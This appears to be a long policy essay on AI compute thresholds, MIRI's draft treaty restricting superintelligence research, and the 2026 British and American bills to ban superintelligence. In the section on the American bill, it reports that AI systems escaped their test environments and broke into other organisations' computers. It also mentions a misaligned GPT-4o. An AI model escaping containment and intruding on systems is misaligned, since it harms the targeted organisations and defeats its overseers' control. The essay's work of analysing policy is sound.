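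Hooker collects many examples of small models beating large ones. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon, with 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best daily score for models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. Developers may have produced some of that rise by preparing their models for the leaderboard's tests, but the rise is too large to dismiss.

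However, these comparisons use parameter counts, while the laws measure training compute in operations. Meta trained the small Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, Llama took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon about 3.8 × 10²⁴. Falcon therefore had more than 22 times as many parameters but took only about five times as much compute. Hooker is right that the smaller run produced the better model, but the example is much less striking when measured in operations.

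DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1, is a stronger case against the thresholds. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the higher European threshold. Training R1 from V3 added little compute, so one of the best reasoning models of early 2025 fell well below that threshold and even further below the American one.

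Hooker complained that lawmakers had not said whether to count every expert in such a model. The answer matters here because a formula using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission has since largely settled the question for Europe by counting the operations a developer actually performs.

Distillation is another way to stay below a line. A developer trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of how officials might verify limits on computing, distillation appears among the main ways that developers could keep a capable model below a threshold. Suppose a teacher took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and uses 100 billion parameters for each token. It writes 2 trillion tokens of training text for a student with 30 billion parameters. Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter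 for each token, and training takes about 6:

teacher's writing: 2 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 4 × 10²³ FLOP

student's training: 6 × 3 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹² = 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP

The total is 7.6 × 10²³, less than a tenth of the higher European line. The European Commission counts the compute the teacher uses to write text if that text stays private, but expressly excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that a company might gain little from distillation, because the Act also allows officials to classify a model by its performance on tests. New York's original bill addressed the gap more directly by naming distillation.

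A ban on training models above the compute threshold gives some protection against distillation that a reporting duty doesn't, because developers couldn't legally train new models above the threshold to distil from. But models above 10²⁵ FLOP already exist, and some companies have published the parameters of very large models, so a ban would also have to deal with models trained before it began.

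### Compute spent after training

Developers can also make a model more capable during use by having it write out its reasoning, or produce many answers and pick the best. The training total does not include the compute this uses. R1-Zero, for example, did much better at competition mathematics when testers generated many answers to each problem and took the most common one.

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the European line, might perform like an unimproved one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, which could put it past the American line. They suggest setting the line about ten times lower to allow for improvements not yet invented, though they do not expect these to let a model skip several generations. They also recommend counting only the main run, since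 fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent.

That advice is now outdated in one respect, because it came a few months before OpenAI released o1 and companies began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning. If a developer performs a large share of the operations after the main training run, a rule that excludes them leaves out a growing part of what makes the model capable. The European and Californian decisions to include those operations look better now, although neither rule would have covered R1.

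GPT-5 is a further difficulty for legal lines based on training compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier. OpenAI has not published either figure. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI had gained more by adding reinforcement learning to a smaller model than by enlarging the main training run. It expected OpenAI to return to larger totals once it had scaled up reinforcement learning.

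Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the thresholds partly by claiming that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 is probably an exception, having outperformed a model trained with more compute. This matters little for a reporting duty with a threshold well below the compute used for either model. But a ban set between the two totals would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

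### How quickly a threshold loses its meaning

Because of algorithmic progress, a fixed line covers less capable models each year. If developers need r times less compute each year for the same capability, then after t years a model that once needed C₀ operations needs

C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ

so the time until the requirement falls by a factor F is t = log F / log r. For example, what needs 10²⁶ operations today needs 10²⁴ once the requirement has fallen a hundredfold. At r = 3, that takes log 100 / log 3, or about 4.2 years.

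| Yearly improvement in methods | Years until 10²⁶ becomes 10²⁵ | Years until it becomes 10²⁴ | Years until it becomes 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 10 times | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The lowest rate has the best support. Ho and colleagues (2024), whose work Heim and Koessler cite, studied language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold fall each year, with a range of 5 to 14 months. A hundredfold fall takes 6.6 halvings, which would take 2.8 to 7.8 years across that range. They measured performance by how well models predicted text, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability could fall faster or slower.

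The tenfold rate is the higher estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list. The rates of 6 and 60 are assumptions that show how sensitive the result is to the rate. Sixtyfold progress would be extraordinary at the frontier, but it is easier to imagine for a laboratory that is catching up, because it can copy published methods and train on the output of better models.

Gundlach and colleagues found that better methods help small training runs less than large ones. If that holds, the decay might also be slower below a threshold than these figures suggest.

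Chips also get cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At the threefold rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations and $70 million to train today would take 10²⁴ operations after 4.2 years. That would cost $700,000 at today's prices, but about $175,000 by then, because the computation a dollar buys would have doubled twice. Thousands of organisations could spend $175,000 on a single training run, whereas very few can spend $70 million.

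The AI Act lets the Commission adjust the line as algorithms and hardware improve. Heim and Koessler describe why officials may hesitate to lower it. Lowering it in step with better methods keeps it tracking the same capability, but also makes it cover more and more small companies and academics. Even an unchanged line covers more models each year, because developers keep using more compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028.

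Officials might sensibly raise the line for a reporting duty once experience showed that models of a given size were fairly harmless. But a government that had banned models above a certain capability for fear of extinction could not relax the rule merely because more people were able to break it, and would have to keep lowering the line. At the threefold yearly rate, the line would fall from 10²⁶ to about 4 × 10²³ in five years, which is within the range of the small commercial models that the Commission used to set its lowest line.

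### A first filter or a boundary

Hooker thinks governments adopted compute thresholds without scientific support. None of the laws that used 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ included a reason for choosing that number over a larger or smaller one. She argues that nobody could have justified the choice, because researchers cannot predict which abilities appear at which scale. She also objects that measuring one model's training compute leaves out the system around it. Several smaller models working together, or one with access to tools, may be more dangerous than a single large model.

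Hooker accepts that fixed limits work for some things, including speed and blood alcohol. She says such limits suit quantities with a stable, bell-shaped distribution, whereas compute is highly skewed and changes quickly. The stability of the distribution seems to matter more than its shape. A given blood-alcohol level impairs a driver about as much as it did thirty years ago, so legislators can leave the limit alone, but what a model trained with 10²⁵ operations can do changes over time.

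She would replace the fixed line with a relative one. Each year, regulators would rank models by an index combining compute with tests for the risks that concerned them, and examine the top 5 to 10 per cent. Regulators would have a predictable amount of work, and the line would move as models improved. It would be a poor basis for a ban, because it would prohibit the same share of models each year regardless of how many were dangerous.

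Heim and Koessler answer that Hooker overlooks the purpose of thresholds. They want regulators to use compute only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and to base most safety requirements on the results of that examination. European law already does something similar for online platforms. A platform must assess its risks more thoroughly once it has 45 million monthly users in the Union, although reaching that number does not in itself make it dangerous.

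Both sides think that compute should not decide the matter alone and that regulators should also test capability. They disagree mainly about how many dangerous models a compute threshold will miss when used as a first filter. Suppose that developers train 1,000 models in a year, 10 of them dangerous, and that 50 models are above the threshold, including 8 of the dangerous ones. Regulators who test only those 50 can find most of the dangerous models with a twentieth of the work, and the 42 harmless models are only inspected. The other two dangerous models go untested. If distillation and better methods raise that number to six, Hooker will have been right that the threshold misses too many.

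Heim and Koessler have the stronger argument about the laws now in force, because the filter costs little to apply and nobody has proposed another that works before training. But their defence does not extend easily to a ban. They argue that a crude measure should be paired with less costly and less definitive requirements, and a ban is about as definitive as a requirement can be. In the example, a ban would stop the 42 harmless models as well as the eight dangerous ones.

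They do allow precautionary measures based on compute alone, provided that a developer can have them lifted by showing that they are unnecessary. A temporary halt on training runs above a certain size would not meet this condition. The developer would have to show that a model it was not allowed to train would be safe, and the methods for forecasting abilities from smaller models are not yet good enough for that.

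## A draft treaty that bans research as well as large training runs

In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty that would limit training compute and also ban some kinds of research. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition of states in halting progress towards ASI, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI systems. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist yet. They also try to define in legal language which AI research should stop and which should continue.

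The draft defines ASI as an AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a system against that definition. Scher and colleagues therefore add a presumption that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build ASI. An accuser would then only have to prove how much compute the developer used.

### The limits on training and chips

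| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training an existing model further | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model | Below 10²² FLOP | Needs no approval |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

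The H100 is an NVIDIA chip that many AI companies use, and an H100-equivalent is any hardware with the same computing speed. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a well-funded university laboratory has about 16. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their top speed would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could therefore train a small model but would find it impractical to train a prohibited one.

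For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to hand over its code and an estimate of the compute, and give officials supervised access to its data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical agency, the Coalition Technical Body, could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause. The developer could use only techniques on the agency's whitelist.

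Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models' capabilities, but they write that no one can confidently predict these before training. They admit that "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels". In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), a talk about an earlier version of the treaty, Scher compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver doesn't know where the edge is but knows it is getting closer, so has a reason to brake now.

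The draft's main limit is below the compute used to train some models that companies had already released. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. The draft would let people keep using these models but not train them much further. The cost of the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1 suggests that it took about 5 per cent as much compute as V3, or roughly 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If so, the draft's limit on further training would have stopped it.

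### Why limit research as well

If the compute developers need for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, the size at which inspectors start monitoring clusters must fall just as fast to keep the same protection. At that rate, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years (log 16 ÷ log 3). MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, so inspectors would next have to monitor those. Scher and colleagues doubt that a government could monitor everyone's computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

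Steady progress would at least give governments time to see that the treaty was failing, but a sudden jump might not. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of ordinary progress. They also worry about approaches other than deep learning. These would probably need far less compute, so limits on chips and training would offer little protection against them.

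Researchers can develop many new methods with very little hardware. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study that found that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work that used fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, which is half the amount the draft treaty lets anyone keep without inspection. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and researchers need a bigger training run to find out which ones fail. Under the treaty, that run would have to take place in a monitored facility, where inspectors would look for unfamiliar techniques. The compute limits would therefore make illegal research harder to use, even if they did not stop anyone from doing it.

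*The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold back progress for more than a few months. Ideally, these would cover only work that increases general capabilities, but the paper leaves the exact scope to others. Scher also leaves the scope open, deliberately, in his 2026 paper on how inspectors could verify a research ban.

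### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII of the November draft is an attempt to define that scope. It restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the treaty harder to verify, and it names four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI systems, if they would significantly increase capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed
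- methods for training a model across many scattered computers, or for evading the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Officials would classify restricted research as Controlled or Banned. Governments would have to monitor Controlled Research and make it available for international review. They would have to prevent Banned Research, and could not fund, teach or publish it.

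The treaty would exempt and encourage work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, provided that it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". But the proviso gives officials no way to tell whether a project advances those capabilities, which is the hardest question. The treaty also sets numerical limits on training but attaches no numbers to the words "materially", "significantly" and "dramatically".

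The coalition's Research Controls division would answer researchers' questions about the boundaries and could redraw them as circumstances changed. In an emergency, the agency's Director-General could change them immediately, but the change would need the Executive Council's approval to last more than 30 days. The council's first members would be the United States and China.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that makes them more capable or more efficient. It also restricts all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning, and its Article VIII has no exemption for applications. This wording would miss fewer dangerous developments than the other draft's, but it would also restrict a great deal of ordinary computer science.

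Neither version deals well with the software around a model. A better harness can make a model more capable without retraining, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The November draft's first category covers methods for *training* general-purpose systems, and the companion draft's definition explicitly excludes methods that do not change a model's parameters, such as prompting. Yet in their notes, Scher and colleagues say the prohibition needs to cover better algorithms for running models as well as for training them. An official could probably close this gap by redrawing the categories, but the current text does not clearly do so.

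### The 2017 translation paper

If the treaty had been in force in June 2017 and Google had asked whether its researchers could publish "Attention Is All You Need", the official would have seen a translation program. The training run was far too small to need approval, since 16 H100s could repeat it in about 24 minutes at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

Vaswani and colleagues wrote that they planned to try the design on images, audio and video, but many other papers that year also reported a better network that its inventors hoped to use elsewhere. The design also needed far less compute than its best rival, which a cautious official might have called a dramatic reduction. But Article VIII concerns the compute needed for general-purpose systems on the way to superintelligence, and nobody had a general-purpose system in 2017.

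An honest official would probably have exempted the work as research on a specific application. The November draft would then have allowed the innovation that Scher and colleagues use to explain why research needs restricting. The companion draft covers new architectures that make AI more efficient, so it would more likely have restricted the work. But that coverage would also have restricted a large part of the field.

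The monitoring of training runs would have given officials another chance to intervene. GPT-3's training run was well above the monitoring threshold, so in 2020 OpenAI would have needed approval and could have used only whitelisted techniques. But the whitelist approves techniques regardless of their purpose. If the agency had listed the transformer so that companies could train better translation programs, OpenAI could have relied on the same entry to train GPT-3. To block GPT-3, inspectors would have had to refuse it because of what it might become, when even its developers could forecast its loss but not its abilities.

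The comparison is somewhat unfair to the draft, because Scher and colleagues wrote it for a world that already has general-purpose models. If someone today found a way to train language models with a seventh of the compute, Article VIII would plainly cover it. The draft is therefore much more useful for stopping improvements to known general systems than for identifying a new kind of general system while it still looks like a tool.

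### A protein-structure model and a theorem prover

AlphaFold is an easier case. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In 2020 DeepMind could have told an official with confidence that AlphaFold would only ever predict structures, and the official could have exempted it under the wording on drug discovery and scientific research.

The research behind such a model is harder to classify than the model itself. AlphaFold 2 relied on attention, as the transformer does. If biologists working on proteins found a way to calculate attention with much less compute, language-model developers might be able to use it too. The official would then have to allow the protein model but consider restricting part of the paper describing the model. A large biological model could face delays even if its purpose was clearly exempt. The protein model xTrimoPGLM, for example,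 used so much compute that its developers would have needed permission from American and Chinese inspectors. The draft does let the agency create carve-outs for medical and similar work, with a presumption that it will approve such runs.

Whether a draft would restrict research on a theorem prover depends on how the prover works. Some provers contain no machine learning and search for a proof by applying fixed rules of logic. The November draft would not restrict research on these unless that approach began to look like a route to ASI. The companion draft would, because it covers every AI paradigm beyond machine learning.

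AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024, was trained with reinforcement learning and only did mathematics. An official that summer could have cited AlphaZero, which was trained similarly, as a good precedent for an exemption. Within about a year, o1, DeepSeek-R1 and experiments by Huan and colleagues had shown that such training could also improve general language models, sometimes well beyond mathematics.

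In 2024 an official would probably have been wise to put AlphaProof's methods in the Controlled class, so that DeepMind could continue under supervision. The class for doubtful cases is one of the draft's better features, but it helps less once the work is public, because other researchers will still know the method even if officials reclassify it.

### Verifying the ban and reporting accidental discoveries

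Article IX would require each country to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in fields close to restricted research, tells them what is restricted, and punishes violations. International inspectors could interview these researchers, track where they work, and station auditors inside organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from restricted research.

How practical it is to enforce a research ban depends on how many people inspectors must watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. If the next advance comes from large language models, watching the companies' staff might be enough. But according to the draft treaty's notes, a few researchers with ordinary hardware could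 develop an alternative paradigm. Those researchers might come from any of these groups.

The national agency would also have to provide a secure way of reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries". If a hospital's software team found a training method that cut compute tenfold, it would report the method to the agency instead of publishing it. This is sensible, because even a careful classification system will approve some projects that turn out badly. But the team would have to realise what it had found, and most of the field saw no general system coming from the sentiment unit that OpenAI reported in 2017. Article IX also doesn't guarantee that teams reporting their own discoveries will escape the penalties, which might tempt some teams to keep quiet.

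Scher (2026) lists 28 ways of verifying a research ban, including whistleblowers, search warrants, sting operations and software that screens a company's code. Another is to make organisations register their research plans in advance, which could prevent some accidental violations and make it harder for cheats to claim ignorance. Scher adds that "predicting downstream effects of research is inherently difficult", and that some violations would result from officials' classification errors. Officials reviewing registered plans would therefore face the same problem as they would have in classifying the transformer.

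Scher also makes a suggestion that is easier to check. To keep models from automating AI research, an agreement could limit code to 5 per cent of a model's training tokens and require the finished model to score below some level on tests of AI research. Inspectors could count the tokens before training began. But 5 per cent of 8 trillion tokens is 400 billion tokens of code, and GPT-2's French suggests that a model can learn a skill from very little data. Scher says that evaluators cannot yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

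A ban might greatly reduce research even if inspectors missed many violations, because most people obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher informally guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. His estimate concerns human effort. Once AI systems can do the research, a violator needs only a model and some hidden chips, and inspectors learn much less from interviewing scientists. *The Closing Window* raises the same concern. In his earlier talk, Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's "big question marks", and he remains uncertain about it in his later paper.

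### Nuclear secrets

When people tell Scher that nobody could ban AI research, he replies that governments already restrict research in other fields. The draft's main precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under the Act, all data on making atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power was secret unless the Atomic Energy Commission decided to release it. This applied even to something a private citizen had just thought of, so lawyers call such information "born secret".

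The nuclear rule is severe, but an official can apply it by reading the document. A paper on producing fissile material is about that subject however people later use it, but an official reading the 2017 translation paper would have had to forecast how other people would use it. A true equivalent for AI would make every new machine-learning method secret until a commission released it. That would have covered the transformer along with almost everything else. The nuclear rule proved too broad for industry, and in 1954 Congress passed a new Act that let private companies share some of the data so that they could build power stations.

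American courts have never settled whether a ban on publishing AI methods would be constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before it reached the Supreme Court. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a 1990s dispute over export controls on cryptography, an appeals court treated computer code as protected speech, but the decision was later withdrawn. Scher concludes that neither case provides strongly binding precedent, so such a ban would face a serious challenge with an uncertain result.

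### Biological research

At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for work with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and ruled out certain especially dangerous experiments. Scher and colleagues cite this as evidence that scientists may accept limits when they are unsure they can contain a new risk. The biologists could identify many of the worrying experiments by the organisms and genes involved. AI researchers couldn't list materials in this way, because a translation system and a general system may use the same architecture and be trained on similar text.

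In 2014 the US government paused its funding for some research that could make pathogens more dangerous. Scher points out that people often describe this as a pause on the research itself, but it applied only to government funding. A similar measure would have less effect on AI, because private companies do most of the frontier work.

Under American policy on risky pathogen research, extra oversight depends partly on whether a project can be "reasonably anticipated" to produce certain dangerous results. Reviewers do not have to be certain, and a scientist is not at fault for a result that no competent person would have expected. This is fairer to researchers than Article VIII, which depends on what research *would* do, with no test of whether anyone could have foreseen it.

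The test would work better for some AI developments than for others. A reviewer in 2020 could reasonably have anticipated that a larger GPT-3 would be more capable, though not in which ways, but a reviewer in 2017 could not have anticipated that a translation method would lead to GPT-3. The experts surveyed about emergent misalignment did not foresee it either. A treaty that adopted this test would excuse the sudden, unexpected advances that are one of Scher's main reasons for restricting research. Without the test, researchers could break the rules by making an unexpected discovery.

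### Vagueness and the use of intent

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a legal study of superintelligence, argues that pre-emptive bans offer "moral clarity but practical difficulty", because the law cannot easily define in computational terms what makes a machine like a human mind. Scher and colleagues instead use "general cognitive capabilities" as their test, which is hardly easier to measure. A researcher might well have to guess whether Article VIII covers a project, and the US Supreme Court objected in 1926 to laws that make people guess in this way.

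The draft partly addresses this uncertainty by letting researchers ask the Research Controls division for a ruling. A company with lawyers could get one before spending any money, much as companies ask tax authorities about a planned transaction. A student testing an idea on a laptop probably would not ask, and might not realise that the ban could apply.

In online discussions of possible AGI bans, people have suggested basing the ban on intent instead. Criminal law already uses intent, since whether a killing is murder may depend on what the killer meant to do. A country could make it illegal to try to build programs that can learn and act in full generality. Such a law would discourage researchers who want to publish their work and see it as acceptable, even if the police could not catch everyone. It would also clearly cover OpenCog and several large companies, which have said publicly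 that they are trying to build AGI.

A law based on researchers' intent would not have covered the transformer, because its inventors were trying to improve machine translation. Companies could also avoid the word "AGI" and describe the same work as building a scientific assistant. One participant in these discussions pointed out that the old American controls on cryptography made exporting strong encryption illegal but did not prevent it. A law based on intent may slow a field considerably and still fall well short of ensuring that nobody, including intelligence agencies, builds the forbidden system.

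### Harmless work and the power to redraw the lines

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They hope their restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI, though they may have to be "somewhat broad" within it. MIRI said more bluntly, when it announced the draft, that the agreement effectively halts all work that advances general AI capabilities. Halting this work is defensible if one believes, as MIRI does, that the likely alternative is extinction. Someone who thinks the danger is much lower would give more weight to the loss of translation programs and chip designs that nobody would build.

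They may also underestimate the effect on other fields. Chemists and doctors increasingly use general methods from machine learning, and a ban on publishing better ones would affect them even if their own projects were exempt. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude spellcheckers and image recognition. They kept it broad because a ban limited to machine learning might push researchers towards other methods that nobody was monitoring. In his 2026 paper, Scher adds that even well-meaning officials could damage unrestricted research by applying the rules badly, and that governments could use the inspections for surveillance or political repression.

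The Research Controls division would have unusually wide discretion, since it would both interpret and change the definition of restricted research. A method could be legal when a laboratory began a project and banned before it finished. Article VIII gives individual researchers no right of appeal. Scher and colleagues point to the US agency that decides from day to day which nuclear information is secret, and argue that any rule of this kind needs someone to settle its exact boundaries. A fixed list would also go out of date quickly. According to a footnote in the companion draft, AlphaGo is only a decade old but already doesn't fit neatly into today's division of AI work between pre-training, post-training and inference.

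They answer the broader worry about authoritarian government by arguing that uncontrolled development is worse, because it could give a few people control of a superintelligence. They suggest transparency, narrow powers and shared control between countries as safeguards. The division would answer to the two governments on the Executive Council, China and the United States, each of which could veto its decisions. The vetoes would protect the two governments from each other, but would do little for a scientist whose project both wanted to stop. They could also prevent the agency from correcting its mistakes. If officials cleared a translation method and later realised it was leading towards a general system, the Director-General could restrict it for 30 days, but either government could then let the restriction lapse.

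## The British and American bills of 2026 to ban superintelligence

Ten months after MIRI published its draft treaty, legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that earlier that summer, AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

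Both bills define the forbidden system by what it can do. Each also adds rules that would take effect before such a system is built, because a finished superintelligence might be impossible to stop. The British bill would restrict what it calls precursors, and the American bill would pause the largest training runs.

### The British definition

The campaign group ControlAI drafted the British bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, as it explains in *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The published draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, covers any AI system that could seriously harm British national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", which are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes almost the same words from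 the bill that went to Parliament.

This definition does not compare the system with people, so a court would not have to decide how much weight to give to mathematics or memory, as it would with a test of general intelligence. But the definition also does not require the system to be general. A program that could only break into networks might qualify if it could disable military communications, even if people chose every target. Few researchers would call such a program a superintelligence.

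Sobel had earlier proposed a different definition, in an amendment to another bill that would have let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the earlier definition covered systems able to do all three of the following: "autonomously compromise national security", escape human oversight and upend international stability. The new definition drops the word "autonomously" and joins its verbs with "or", so being able to circumvent the authorities could be enough. The draft also leaves open whether a system must be able to defeat one of the four authorities or all of them.

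### Precursors and who decides what they are

The draft has three kinds of precursor:

| Precursor | Meaning | What the Home Secretary must list | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | A measurable input that is essential to building superintelligence | Compute | Major suppliers record who uses it and for what |
| Skill | An ability whose improvement suggests that superintelligence is getting closer | Cyberattack, manipulating people, obtaining money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology | Developers take precautions against improving it |
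| Accelerant | A research goal that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible | Automated AI research and development | Pursuing it is a crime |

The Home Secretary would make regulations to decide what else counts. Parliament would have to vote to approve any further skill, whereas most other regulations would take effect unless Parliament objected. The drafters apparently meant to require a vote on new accelerants too, but the clause refers to the wrong subsection.

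The draft sets no compute threshold. Major suppliers of compute would have to keep a register of their customers, and any supplier who suspected a customer of breaking the law would have to report it. The draft defines compute as hardware designed or set up mainly to speed up AI, so a graphics card bought for video games might not count.

A system has a precursor skill only if it can use the skill "independently". An agent that breaks into a computer system by itself would have the cyberattack skill, but a model that explains hacking to a person who then does the work would not. A developer could not avoid the rule by having an employee carry out the system's instructions, because the draft disregards that kind of human involvement.

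The Home Secretary would prescribe the precautions, which must require developers to filter out training data likely to improve a precursor skill, make sure that training does not reward the skill, and look for other abilities that might carry over to it. Each is difficult. GPT-2, for example, learned some French despite such filtering. Whether training in one field carries over to another depends partly on the training method, so a developer could easily miss a connection. The draft makes some allowance for this by requiring the Home Secretary to explain to Parliament how each precaution is supposed to work, and to review that explanation at least every six months.

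Anyone who intentionally or recklessly worked to develop a superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally order the model destroyed. Intentionally pursuing an accelerant would also carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

Recklessness matters most for developers who are not trying to build a superintelligence. The prosecution would have to show a substantial risk that the work would lead to one, and that a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have taken more care or stopped. But the draft presumes a substantial risk if the work has materially improved a precursor skill. Ignoring the prescribed precautions would normally be enough to prove the second point.

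Under the British draft, the court must consider how foreseeable the risk was, which Article VIII of MIRI's draft treaty does not require. The British draft is also better on accidental discoveries, because it requires the Home Secretary to set up a scheme that lets people who took the proper measures report an accident without fear of prosecution. The treaty gives them no such assurance.

### Whether the American bill covers systems that match people

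*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar issued before introducing the bill, gives two definitions of superintelligence. One covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a wide variety of fields, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

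In accounts of the bill as introduced, the first definition covers AI that surpasses humans, not AI that only matches them. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes AI that "surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields". ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* uses the phrase "superior to humans in most domains". The Associated Press, which received the bill before its release, also used "exceeds" in a report that the Los Angeles Times published as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). These are paraphrases, but they agree closely enough to suggest that the sponsors dropped "match" from the final text.

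The bill would ban both AGI and superintelligence with the wording "match or exceed". With "surpasses", it would allow a system exactly as capable as people, though a developer could hardly aim for that level and be sure of not going past it.

Which people the model is compared with matters just as much. Suppose examiners test a model in 100 fields. It is better than ordinary adults in 70, equal in 10 and worse in 20, so it surpasses them in most fields. It is better than experienced professionals in 30, equal in 25 and worse in 45, so it matches or exceeds them in 55 fields but surpasses them in only 30. Both wordings ban the model if the comparison is with ordinary adults, but only "match or exceed" is likely to ban it if the comparison is with professionals.

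### The American pause and penalties

According to the Standard, the pause would cover any system trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations, and the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already released. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, the Los Angeles Times reports.

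The threshold is the one the European Union uses for its heavier duties, so it has the same weaknesses. For example, the pause would have allowed DeepSeek to train V3 and R1.

The pause deals with fine-tuning better than most compute rules do, because it depends on the size of the model, not the size of the new training run. Even fine-tuning on a few thousand examples would be illegal if the model was above the threshold. It seems the pause would also ban training a misaligned model on good examples to repair it, as OpenAI's researchers did with GPT-4o. A company should probably be able to do that during a pause.

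Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others a 10-year ban from the AI industry. Sanders and Casar compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the two call the "corporate death penalty". According to MeriTalk, this legal action dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

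### When each rule would first apply

| Rule | Earliest point at which it applies | What a prosecutor would need to show |
|---|---|---|
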